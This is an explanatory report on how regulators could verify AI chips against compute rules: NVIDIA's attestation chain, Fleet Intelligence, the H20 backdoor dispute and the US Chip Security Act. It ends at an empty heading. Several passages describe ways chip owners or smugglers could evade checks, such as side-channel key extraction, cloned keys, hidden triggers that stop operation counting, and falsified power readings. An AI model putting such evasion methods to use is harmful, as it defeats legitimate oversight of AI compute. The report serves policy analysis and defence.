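# Checking AI chips against compute rules without revealing their designs

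## What regulators ask of AI chips and what chip makers keep secret

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips running for weeks or months, and very few companies can make them. The American firm NVIDIA leads in design, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates advanced fabrication. Because so few companies are involved, governments have turned to compute governance, which regulates AI through the chips used to train and run it. The United States restricts exports of the fastest chips. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and several proposed treaties would limit training itself.

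A rule of this kind is only as effective as the checks on compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the American, European and British arrangements and found that none included an independent technical means of confirming what developers report about their own computing. Export controls have a similar gap once a chip has left the country. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could hold sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

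The most direct check would be to read the chip's design. Someone with the complete design and enough time could work out whether the chip contains a tracking function, how fast it runs with every limit removed, and whether its internal counters count correctly. Chip makers do not publish their complete designs, which makes their claims hard to check, as the dispute over NVIDIA's H20 shows. NVIDIA made the H20 to fit under US export limits and sell in China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company and demanded explanations and documents about "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and Beijing wants assurance that Washington cannot locate the chips. NVIDIA denied that any back door existed, and repeated the denial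 in a public statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The statement recommends internal testing and independent validation, but it contains no design evidence that a buyer could use to check the denial.

### Claims a regulator may want checked

In verification research, the prover is the party that claims to comply, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. The prover may be a company answering to its own government or a state answering to another state under a treaty. Some claims require the verifier to know much more about the chip's internals than others do.

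| Claim | Evidence available without the design | What the design would settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | A signature from a secret key held in that one chip | Whether anyone can read the key out |
| Location | The delay before a signed reply reaches a known server | Whether anyone can read the key out |
| Speed | Timed test programs | Whether the maker has locked away a faster mode |
| Firmware (the chip's built-in control software) | A signed fingerprint of the loaded firmware, for comparison with an approved one | What the approved firmware does |
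| Amount of computation | Electricity use, billing records, the chip's own counters | Whether the counters catch everything |
| Kind of computation, such as training a model or running a finished one | Patterns in power and network use, saved traces of the chip's memory | Whether the traces are complete |

A verifier can check a chip's identity and location with almost no knowledge of its design, as long as the key the maker put in the chip stays secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an owner who reads the key could copy it to a second chip, leave that chip in a permitted country, and use it to answer checks meant for the original, which has been moved elsewhere.

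The amount of computation is harder to check. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already counts its arithmetic operations and memory transfers. But Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for a rule, because engineers built them for debugging and because firmware can access them. Electricity meters avoid that problem but cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published figure for how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

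To identify what kind of computation chips are running, researchers have trained classifiers that recognise AI training in a data centre with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That accuracy was measured in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on an owner who disguises the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so a verifier could be confident about that activity only by monitoring nearly all the relevant clusters.

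### The layers of one chip

"The design" is really several bodies of information in several hands. The H100, with its 80 billion transistors, is a convenient example.

The outermost layer is the public specification, which includes peak speeds, memory size, power draw and the manuals that programmers need. NVIDIA publishes it because customers could not use the chip without it.

Engineers generate the layout from register-transfer level code, or RTL, a text description of the circuit. NVIDIA holds this code. A rival could copy years of engineering from it, and an attacker could search it for weaknesses. Chip designers also license ready-made blocks from specialist vendors under contracts that forbid passing them on, so a regulator who asks a chip maker for RTL is often asking for other firms' secrets too. *BlindMarket* (2026), a proposal for trading these blocks, describes a similar problem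 within the industry. Customers want to verify a block before buying it, but verification tends to expose the vendor's design, and the requirements customers give the vendor reveal their own plans.

The layout is the geometric pattern that the factory prints. NVIDIA has to share it with TSMC so that TSMC can make the chip. Layouts also often include small circuits from the factory's own library, which the designer uses under a confidentiality agreement.

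Chip makers give every customer the firmware in machine-readable form but keep the source code. An H100 checks for the maker's signature before it runs firmware, so the maker still has power over the chip after selling it. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that NVIDIA once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. A government could put a compliance rule in the firmware too.

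Two kinds of key protect this arrangement. NVIDIA keeps the key that signs firmware, and it fuses a separate secret key into each chip during manufacture. These keys are secret mainly for security rather than commercial advantage. Anyone who held them could forge a chip's answers, so a regulator has as much reason as NVIDIA to want them hidden.

TSMC owns the factory process (the materials, machine settings and sequence of steps), so NVIDIA could not hand over all of it even if it wanted to.

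Chip makers also have legal reasons for secrecy. A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Publishing the secret ends that protection permanently, but showing it to one reviewer under a duty of confidence does not. Rivals can generally buy a chip and take it apart legally, so firms guard whatever that would not reveal. US export rules cover the know-how for making a controlled chip as well as the chip itself, so a company could need a government licence to give its RTL to a foreign inspector.

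### Interface and implementation

Regulators may not need most of what chip makers keep secret. A compliance interface is the set of published commands, data formats and tests used to show that a chip meets a rule. The implementation is the circuits, layout and firmware that produce the chip's answers. A government could publish the full interface and require every maker to support it, while letting each keep its implementation secret.

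Correct answers at the interface do not prove that a chip will always follow the rules. A chip could count operations properly until it receives one particular 128-bit number, then stop counting. There are 2^128 such numbers, about 3.4 × 10^38. A tester trying a billion every second would need roughly 10^22 years to try them all, and until the right one came up, the chip would give the same answers as a compliant one. Much simpler cheating can also pass tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cleaned the exhaust only then.

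In Shavit's scheme for monitoring training, firmware interrupts the chip at random moments and records a fingerprint of the model held in its memory. Inspectors later ask the owner for training records that account for each fingerprint. Attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the firmware it runs, can show that the approved logging firmware is in place, but the verifier must still trust the chip maker to sign only firmware that really logs. Shavit concedes that a maker and an owner could collude on a version with a hidden way to turn off logging, which becomes a serious worry when the owner is a powerful state.

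Full disclosure would not end the need for trust either, because an inspector with every file would still have to establish that the physical chip matches them. RTL describes the chip the designer ordered, but somebody with access to the layout or the factory could add a circuit that is not in the RTL. O'Gara and colleagues note that the growing complexity of chips makes such additions harder for defenders to find.

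### Careless firms, smugglers and states

How much this matters depends on who is trying to cheat. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes settings by how much attackers mind being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and in an openly adversarial one, they do not care whether they are caught. Ansari instead sorts adversaries by their means.

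A careless or corner-cutting firm ranks lowest on both counts. It owns its chips lawfully and has a business to lose. It is unlikely to take a chip apart, but it may run old firmware or arrange its work to stay under a reporting threshold. Signed firmware and a properly enforced start-up check, which chips like the H100 already have in some form, deal with most of these problems.

The smuggler has the chip in hand and a buyer who will pay for a working one. Ansari expects attackers at this level to use selective physical attacks with equipment that anyone can buy, such as measuring a chip's power draw to infer its key, or disturbing its voltage as it checks a licence. Existing security features offer limited help, because their designers built them for cloud customers and did not account for physical attacks on the chip. The smuggler has to avoid discovery until the chip crosses the border,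 but the new owner may have little to fear from it afterwards, since the exporting government cannot send inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) makes the same point about lawful sales, noting that the licence conditions on NVIDIA's H200 are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

A state can use laboratories to cut into a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari argues that such attacks do not scale, because nobody can edit thousands of chips one at a time, and regards a back door inserted during design, packaging or fabrication as the greater danger. This argument is sound for attacks that must be repeated on every chip but weaker for flaws in shared firmware, where one laboratory's discovery may work on every chip that runs the same code.

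These differences determine how strong the protection has to be. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if it makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. A tamper-evident measure doesn't prevent an attack but lets an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply. They place tamper-resistant measures, which make tampering too expensive for some attackers but not others, between the two.

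Tamper evidence is easier to build, and it can be enough because an inspector need not examine every chip. Suppose a fraction q of a prover's chips carries evidence of a forbidden training run, either a recorded fingerprint or signs of tampering. The chance that s randomly chosen chips all miss it is (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p, the inspector therefore needs

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

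Shavit considered a case with ten million chips worldwide and a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations, which the verifier wants to catch within 30 days with 90% probability. This makes q about 0.00012 and s about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector checks a thousand chips a year, the work requires about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips and shrinks as the forbidden run gets larger.

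All of this assumes that inspectors have access to the chips. Ansari concludes that tamper-evident assurance on the IAEA model is the right standard for chip rules generally. That seems right for a treaty whose members accept inspections, and for firms under domestic law. But the standard does little about smuggled chips, because nobody will inspect them for evidence of tampering. CNAS similarly recommends tamper-evident chips as a next step where occasional inspections are possible, and tamper-proofing later to make inspections less necessary.

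### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's survey sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Several appear at more than one readiness level because a simple version exists but a robust one does not.

| Readiness | Main examples |
| --- | --- |
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls, suspension of cloud accounts, reporting of large training runs |
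| Near-term: engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, software-based location checks, chip registries, attestation on existing commercial hardware |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, a separate sealed processor that checks the chip, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign, limits on chip-to-chip communication built into the chip |

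Domestic regulators can do a fair amount with the first two rows, but a treaty between rivals would rely on the third. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature. Physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment are exceptions, since Ansari includes them in the core for a treaty and governments could use both today. Ansari rated the mechanisms alone, without an expert panel, using published work. Unpublished work inside chip companies may be further along.

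Most of the checks regulators can deploy now rely on invoices, power lines and site visits, so they hardly involve the chip's design and raise few secrecy concerns. Nearly everything in the table's third row puts a trusted function inside the chip or right beside it, so how that function was built matters to the verifier. Ansari adopts an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Chip manufacturing may spread to more countries in that time, and governments would then lose some of their power to require such functions.

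### What to ask of each arrangement

Any arrangement for checking chips must settle who receives the maker's disclosures and whether they cover an interface, some of the firmware, the RTL of one block, or everything. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who the verifiers would be, why anyone should trust them, and whether the information they gather would harm proprietary interests. Buyers have a stake too. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials listen in. It never came into wide use, partly because of privacy fears and technical weaknesses.

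The verifier must still take something on trust, whether a key, a factory or a reviewer's word. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes to reduce the need for trust by moving the check off the chip. The method would tap every data cable into and out of a data centre, so that neither side has to rely on a processor the other has built.

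The way chips are checked also affects who can supply the chips and who can supply the checks. In December 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), NVIDIA announced that a certain type of cloud company outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of its products for US government audits. NVIDIA therefore supplies the tool used to check its own exports. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks to avoid conflicts of interest. A rule written around one company's private interface would also raise a competition concern, because Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which have their own chip projects, would have to license the interface, imitate it or stay out of the market.

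## NVIDIA's attestation system: a published interface on a closed chip

NVIDIA already sells chips with something close to a compliance interface, although it built the feature for customers rather than regulators. A company that rents AI chips from a cloud provider may not want the provider's staff to see its data or its model. Confidential computing prevents this by running the work in a sealed part of the processor and memory that even the machine's administrators cannot read. NVIDIA introduced it on AI chips with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

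Customers never see the machine, so they use remote attestation to confirm that a real NVIDIA chip, running NVIDIA's firmware, is at the other end. The chip signs a statement about itself that someone elsewhere can check. A regulator who wants to know which chips a company is operating has a similar problem. Ansari considers NVIDIA's system the most relevant one for AI governance at present, because the sealed environment is on the AI chip itself and not only on the server's main processor.

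The exchange follows two public standards. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages a device uses to present its certificates and signed measurements. The Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), supplies the vocabulary. In RATS terms, the chip is the attester, the verifier checks the chip's evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The relying party is the customer when a chip is rented, and it would be the regulator under a compute rule.

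### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signatures, but only the secret key can produce them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the rest of the system from outside NVIDIA in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They concluded, largely from NVIDIA's patents, that only one small processor inside the chip, SEC2, can read the fused key.

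When the chip powers up, a program in permanent memory checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on through several small processors, a process called secure boot. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that secure boot needs no secret on the chip, only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Attestation, however, depends on the fused key staying secret.

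The chip then creates a second key for signing those reports. It combines the fused secret with fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded:

attestation key = f(fused secret, H(firmware))

H is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The chip uses its fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

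Next, the verifier sends a challenge, a random number it has not used before, which the chip has to include in its report. Without this step, an owner could save a good report, change the firmware, and send the old report whenever someone asked.

The report has 64 records, each with the fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also gives version numbers for the firmware and the driver, the program through which the server controls the chip. If n is the challenge, v the version information and m₁ to m₆₄ the fingerprints, the chip returns

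(n, v, m₁, …, m₆₄) and Sign(attestation key; n, v, m₁, …, m₆₄).

The verifier then confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip by following a chain of five certificates. The fused key signed the attestation certificate, an NVIDIA authority signed the certificate for the fused key, and two further signatures lead to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

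In the last step, the verifier compares the fingerprints with reference measurements. NVIDIA generates these whenever it builds a new version of the driver or the firmware, and publishes them in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. The verifier uses the version numbers in the report to determine which files to fetch. The chip passes only if, for every record i that the files cover, the fingerprint mᵢ belongs to Rᵢ, the set of approved values for that record.

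### What is public and what is secret

NVIDIA has made nearly all of the checking procedure public. Anyone can query its server for reference measurements, and IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* documents the commands and file formats. Customers can run NVIDIA's open verifier code on their own machines or send a chip's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the service fetches the right reference file and returns a signed result.

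Much less is public about the chip that produces the evidence.

| Part of the system | Public | Secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages between server and chip | The SPDM standard, the code of NVIDIA's open kernel driver | Source code of the firmware that replies |
| Chip identity | Certificates and their revocation status | The fused key, NVIDIA's signing keys |
| Reference measurements | Signed files of approved fingerprints | Source code of the firmware behind each fingerprint |
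| Checking | Verifier code, a list of what it checks | Nothing essential, since users can run the verifier themselves |
| Security processors | Overview papers, diagrams, patents | How the processors work together, what most control registers do |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software | Manuals | Source code of the parts that encrypt and send a user's work |

Gu and colleagues found the public material on the security processors hard to use. NVIDIA's overview papers show these processors in diagrams but hardly explain what they do. The patents explain more, but they are worded to cover as many designs as possible, so a reader cannot tell which one NVIDIA built.

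A rival chip maker could adopt SPDM and RATS without NVIDIA's permission, and a regulator could then read both companies' reports in much the same way. But NVIDIA's reference files cover only its own products, so each maker would need to publish its own files. Whoever holds the firmware-signing keys decides whose firmware a chip will run, which is a problem for competition as well as security.

### What a pass proves

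NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything the verifier reports after checking a graphics processing unit (GPU), the industry's name for this type of chip. The current version has 31 fields for each chip, including its model and unique identifier, the status of the certificates, and whether the challenge and fingerprints matched. Other fields show whether secure boot was on and whether the debugging functions were off. None of the 31 fields covers the chip's location, its speed or the work it is doing, although a signed identity is a starting point for the location checks that US lawmakers want.

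NVIDIA describes the result as proof that the hardware is genuine and "running authentic NVIDIA firmware". This is accurate, but it covers less than some users expect. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the check still passed after they altered part of the driver. The reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware stored on the card, the fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, but not the driver itself. To check the driver, the customer needs a separate attestation from the server's main processor, and so must also trust that processor's maker, Intel or AMD. The user also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without a chip, and the reply left that question open.

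The greater difficulty for a regulator is that a fingerprint identifies firmware without revealing what it does. If NVIDIA released firmware with a hidden way to stop counting operations, it would publish the fingerprint as usual, and every chip running that firmware would pass. The check would catch an owner who had swapped the firmware, so it is useful to a regulator that trusts NVIDIA but distrusts the owner.

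Running the verifier code locally doesn't change this, because the reference measurements and the revocation list still come from NVIDIA. Adding a second verifier doesn't change it either, at least in the arrangement Intel documents for its attestation service. There, Intel's service and NVIDIA's work side by side, and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU against NVIDIA's reference measurements.

The RATS architecture treats supplying reference values as a separate role, so a regulator could have someone review a firmware version in confidence and then publish its own list of approved fingerprints, perhaps a much shorter one than NVIDIA's. The chips would not need to be modified. NVIDIA would have to show its source code to the reviewer but not to the public, and the regulator would rely on the reviewer's competence instead of NVIDIA's word.

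### What outside researchers could establish

Gu and colleagues wanted to learn how much of the security design someone could check without NVIDIA's help. They used a server with eight H100s and tested one chip at a time. They added recording code to the open parts of NVIDIA's software and watched what the closed parts sent and received.

Software configures a chip through small storage locations called control registers. In confidential mode, a firewall is supposed to hide most of them from the server's administrators. To test this, the researchers read every location in the 16-megabyte range visible to the server, about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the locations returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned error codes, so the firewall evidently works, but 1,042 locations still returned a value. Because NVIDIA does not document its registers,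 the researchers could not tell whether any of these were dangerous, and they called on the company to explain the registers' purpose.

The team also examined six routes that data takes between the server and the chip. On the route that carries management commands, they decoded 1,588 command types and found that NVIDIA encrypts the content of each command but not the queue information around it. Someone who controls the server could track which commands were active, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. On another route, large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal how much data was moving. The team reported all its security findings to NVIDIA before publication.

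The sixth route carries the user's own programs and data through CUDA. Gu and colleagues marked its security as unknown because the relevant code is closed. They also could not determine which processor produces the attestation report. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, it is the Foundation Security Processor, but according to the patents, it is SEC2. They consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors lie inside the trusted part of the chip. It would matter to a regulator who wanted to review only the part that signs the report, or to have that part's design published as an open root of trust, because either would require knowing which part it is.

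These findings have different implications for compute rules than for cloud customers. NVIDIA designed the system to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Under a compute rule, the person running the server may be the suspect, and the regulator cares less about leaked data than about forged reports. Gu and colleagues did not report any forged attestation. But Ruiloba Portilla notes that hardware security features have a mixed record against researchers. NVIDIA's system is also not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari judges that the gap between commercial attestation and a version fit to use against a hostile state is substantial but narrowing.

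### From one chip to a cluster

Companies train leading models on thousands of chips, but the first releases of NVIDIA's confidential computing software for the H100 let a customer's sealed environment use only one GPU. A later mode allowed several, but it encrypted only the traffic between the GPUs and the main processor. Data crossing NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, stayed unencrypted to keep it fast. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) noted that the H100's memory was also unencrypted, and that customers who wanted to protect traffic between GPUs had to send it through the server, which was slower.

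The next generation, Blackwell, removed much of this limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes multi-GPU systems that also encrypt NVLink traffic. The remote party checks signed reports from the Intel processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. NVIDIA has also extended attestation to network cards and the latest NVLink switch, which connects GPUs to one another, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

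A verifier can therefore collect signed reports from most of the important devices in a modern cluster and confirm that each one is genuine and runs approved firmware. But the reports don't show which chips worked together on a particular training run, or whether the owner listed every device, since a chip that doesn't respond produces no report. A verifier would need both facts to check rules about the size of training runs.

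### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has begun to use attestation to keep track of large numbers of chips. In December 2025 it announced a monitoring service, which it made generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent sends readings such as power use, temperature, utilisation, errors and the state of the network links to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Data-centre operators use these readings to find failing or idle hardware.

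NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can see what it collects, and they can save a sample of its output. The agent only reads data and cannot change the server's settings. It also requests an attestation report from each supported chip, daily or on demand, and passes it to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. At the May release, this check worked on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. For some of the hardware that most concerns export officials, the agent therefore provided ordinary readings but no signed attestation.

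That difference matters because the ordinary readings are much easier to falsify. The chip signs its attestation report, so altering the report would invalidate the signature. Figures for power use or utilisation pass through software on a server that the owner controls, and an owner trying to hide a training run could change them. Publishing the agent's code reassures customers about what NVIDIA collects, but it doesn't prevent this tampering, so it gives a regulator little assurance that the figures customers send are accurate.

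Use of the service was voluntary at first. Converge Digest reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA stressed that the service was opt-in and involved no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. The service is meant to support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the service estimates location from server readings and communication delays, so the chips may need no new tracking hardware. NVIDIA also said it would continue to check products at customers' sites.

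The requirement followed new US rules on remote access to AI chips. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules added another hurdle for honest customers. He said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

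Making the service compulsory requires a company to explain why a chip has stopped reporting, which better software could not do. When a voluntary user stops reporting, nobody can draw conclusions from it. Coverage is still small. NVIDIA counted just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs in the service in November 2026, while its own cloud operation runs hundreds of thousands. A smuggler who buys through a company outside the requirement would not encounter the service at all.

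### The H20 dispute

In all of these uses, the party doing the checking trusts NVIDIA. The Chinese government did not trust NVIDIA, and its complaint about the H20 shows how little attestation can do without that trust. The Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that the regulator based its demand on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and that a summons does not usually count as a penalty. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator attributed its suspicion to American AI experts who had "revealed" that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.

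The dispute came at an awkward time for NVIDIA, about two weeks after the Trump administration lifted its block on H20 sales to China, as CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported. NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published the longer denial, which also opposed US proposals to require kill switches.

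No public technical finding settled the dispute. In August 2025, the press reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20 and that NVIDIA had asked suppliers to pause production. Security may not have been the officials' only motive. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that China was trying to triple its output of AI chips, and weaker demand for the H20 would have helped domestic makers. Better evidence from NVIDIA about the chip's security might therefore not have saved its sales.

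An attestation report would have done almost nothing to reassure a government worried only about security, because it would have confirmed that the H20 was running exactly the firmware NVIDIA intended. Ordinary testing would not have helped much either, since a hidden function can stay inactive until it receives a trigger that testers are unlikely to find.

NVIDIA could have let Chinese reviewers read the firmware's source code in a secure room. The reviewers would have needed to compile the code themselves and confirm that the result matched the fingerprints the chips report. Attestation would then have been valuable to Beijing, which could have kept its own list of reviewed versions, used the chips' signed reports to confirm that nothing else was running, and refused each update until its reviewers had read it. This would have addressed most of the risk that NVIDIA might later add a shutdown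 function under pressure from Washington.

To check a function built into the circuits, reviewers would instead have to read the RTL and then examine sample chips to see whether they matched it. NVIDIA would expose its most valuable secrets to a government that supports its competitors, and it might need a US export licence to do so. Even a thorough review could miss something a skilled designer had hidden.

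Chinese buyers could also have protected themselves without seeing any of the design. A tracking function has to send a signal out and a remote shutdown has to receive one, so a data centre can block most ways of doing either by cutting its H20s off from outside networks or inspecting all the traffic that crosses its boundary. A shutdown timer inside the chip would still work, and so might a trigger hidden in ordinary data. Isolation is also impractical for a cloud company whose customers connect from everywhere. But these defences rely on equipment the buyer chooses, so a government that will not take NVIDIA's word may find them more useful than another document from NVIDIA.

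None of these measures could have shown what NVIDIA might later require of its customers. Sixteen months after the summons, NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. It did so openly, with software that customers install themselves, and nothing in that decision suggests the H20 had a back door. A Chinese official could still reasonably conclude that NVIDIA's terms for foreign buyers change with American policy.

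## The Chip Security Act: checking where a chip is

NVIDIA now has its own requirement that some foreign customers prove where their chips are, and Congress may soon make such checks a legal duty. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, after reports that smugglers were still getting export-controlled chips into China. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require makers to include technology to verify a chip's location before exporting it.

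The bill has changed a good deal since then. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June its sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, submitted a further revision, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This revision sets out the whole scheme, from definitions to waivers.

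### A required result and a choice of methods

Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". These are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary adds. The rule would cover data-centre AI chips and the computers built around them. It would exempt ordinary processors, network switches, and companies such as TSMC that make chips but do not design them.

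The definition of a chip security mechanism takes in software, firmware, hardware and physical security. It names three methods and leaves room for others.

| Method | What the checker receives | Whom or what the checker must trust | What the chip must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site | An inspector's count | The inspector | Nothing |
| Periodic statement from a company that controls the chips | An assurance that every chip is accounted for | The company | Nothing |
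| Ping-based location verification | The delay before a signed reply reaches a known server | The chip's key and whoever runs the server | Sign a reply |
| Another method the Secretary accepts | Evidence giving "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

The bill calls a company's statements about its chips "attestations", but they differ from the reports that chips sign about themselves in NVIDIA's system. An American company or its subsidiary could use this method if it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A foreign company would first need the Secretary to judge it reliable. An American cloud provider with a data centre in Malaysia might comply by filing a statement, while a Malaysian competitor had to admit inspectors or answer pings. The Secretary could also vary the requirements by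 region and company, which makes sense if the risk of smuggling varies but gives officials considerable influence over who can compete.

None of the three named methods requires a chip maker to disclose its RTL or firmware source code. The bill sets a required result and leaves the Commerce Department and the companies to work out how to achieve it. It doesn't specify a compliance interface, message formats or test procedures, so each maker could build a system that works only with its own servers, unless Commerce wrote a common format into its rule.

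The June text also lists requirements that it does not direct the Secretary to impose, including a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a set area), and any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. NVIDIA could therefore meet the initial rule with software or firmware on its existing chips. But the text does not prohibit the Secretary from imposing these requirements, and it preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law. An official in Beijing who worried about a shutdown function in the H20 would therefore have no guarantee that the US government will never ask for one.

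### Deadlines, reports and costs

Commerce would begin with a study. From the day the law was signed, it would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish a draft rule, and a year to issue the final one. If the president signed such a law at the end of December 2026, the study would be due in late July 2027, the draft rule in late September, and the final rule at the end of 2027.

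The Secretary would review possible improvements within two years of the law's passage, and then annually for three more years. After completing a review, the Secretary could take up to two years to require stronger mechanisms. On the latest permitted schedule, the first would arrive around the end of 2030.

The final rule "may include" a duty to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would first get a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. The notices would also cover evidence of tampering, such as attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism. The Secretary could keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and could require anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips to supply information for it. A breach would count as a violation of existing export-control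 law.

That register would be commercially sensitive, because a list of who has how many chips and where is close to a customer list for the whole industry. The text applies the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act, which generally keeps information that companies give the government from being released publicly. The Secretary must also give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when designing stronger mechanisms, and support ways of sharing data "while protecting confidential intellectual property". These provisions protect companies from publicity and leaks, but the government would still see a great deal.

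The bill requires cost analysis but sets no limit on costs. Commerce must recommend mechanisms that are cost-effective and technically feasible. Its later reviews must consider effects on chip performance and any new security weaknesses, and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat each method at scale. This estimate may be the most useful, because a smuggler will pay for an attack only if it costs less than the profit on the chips. The Secretary could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. Industry warnings about lost foreign sales reflect the same concern.

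### How the bill changed

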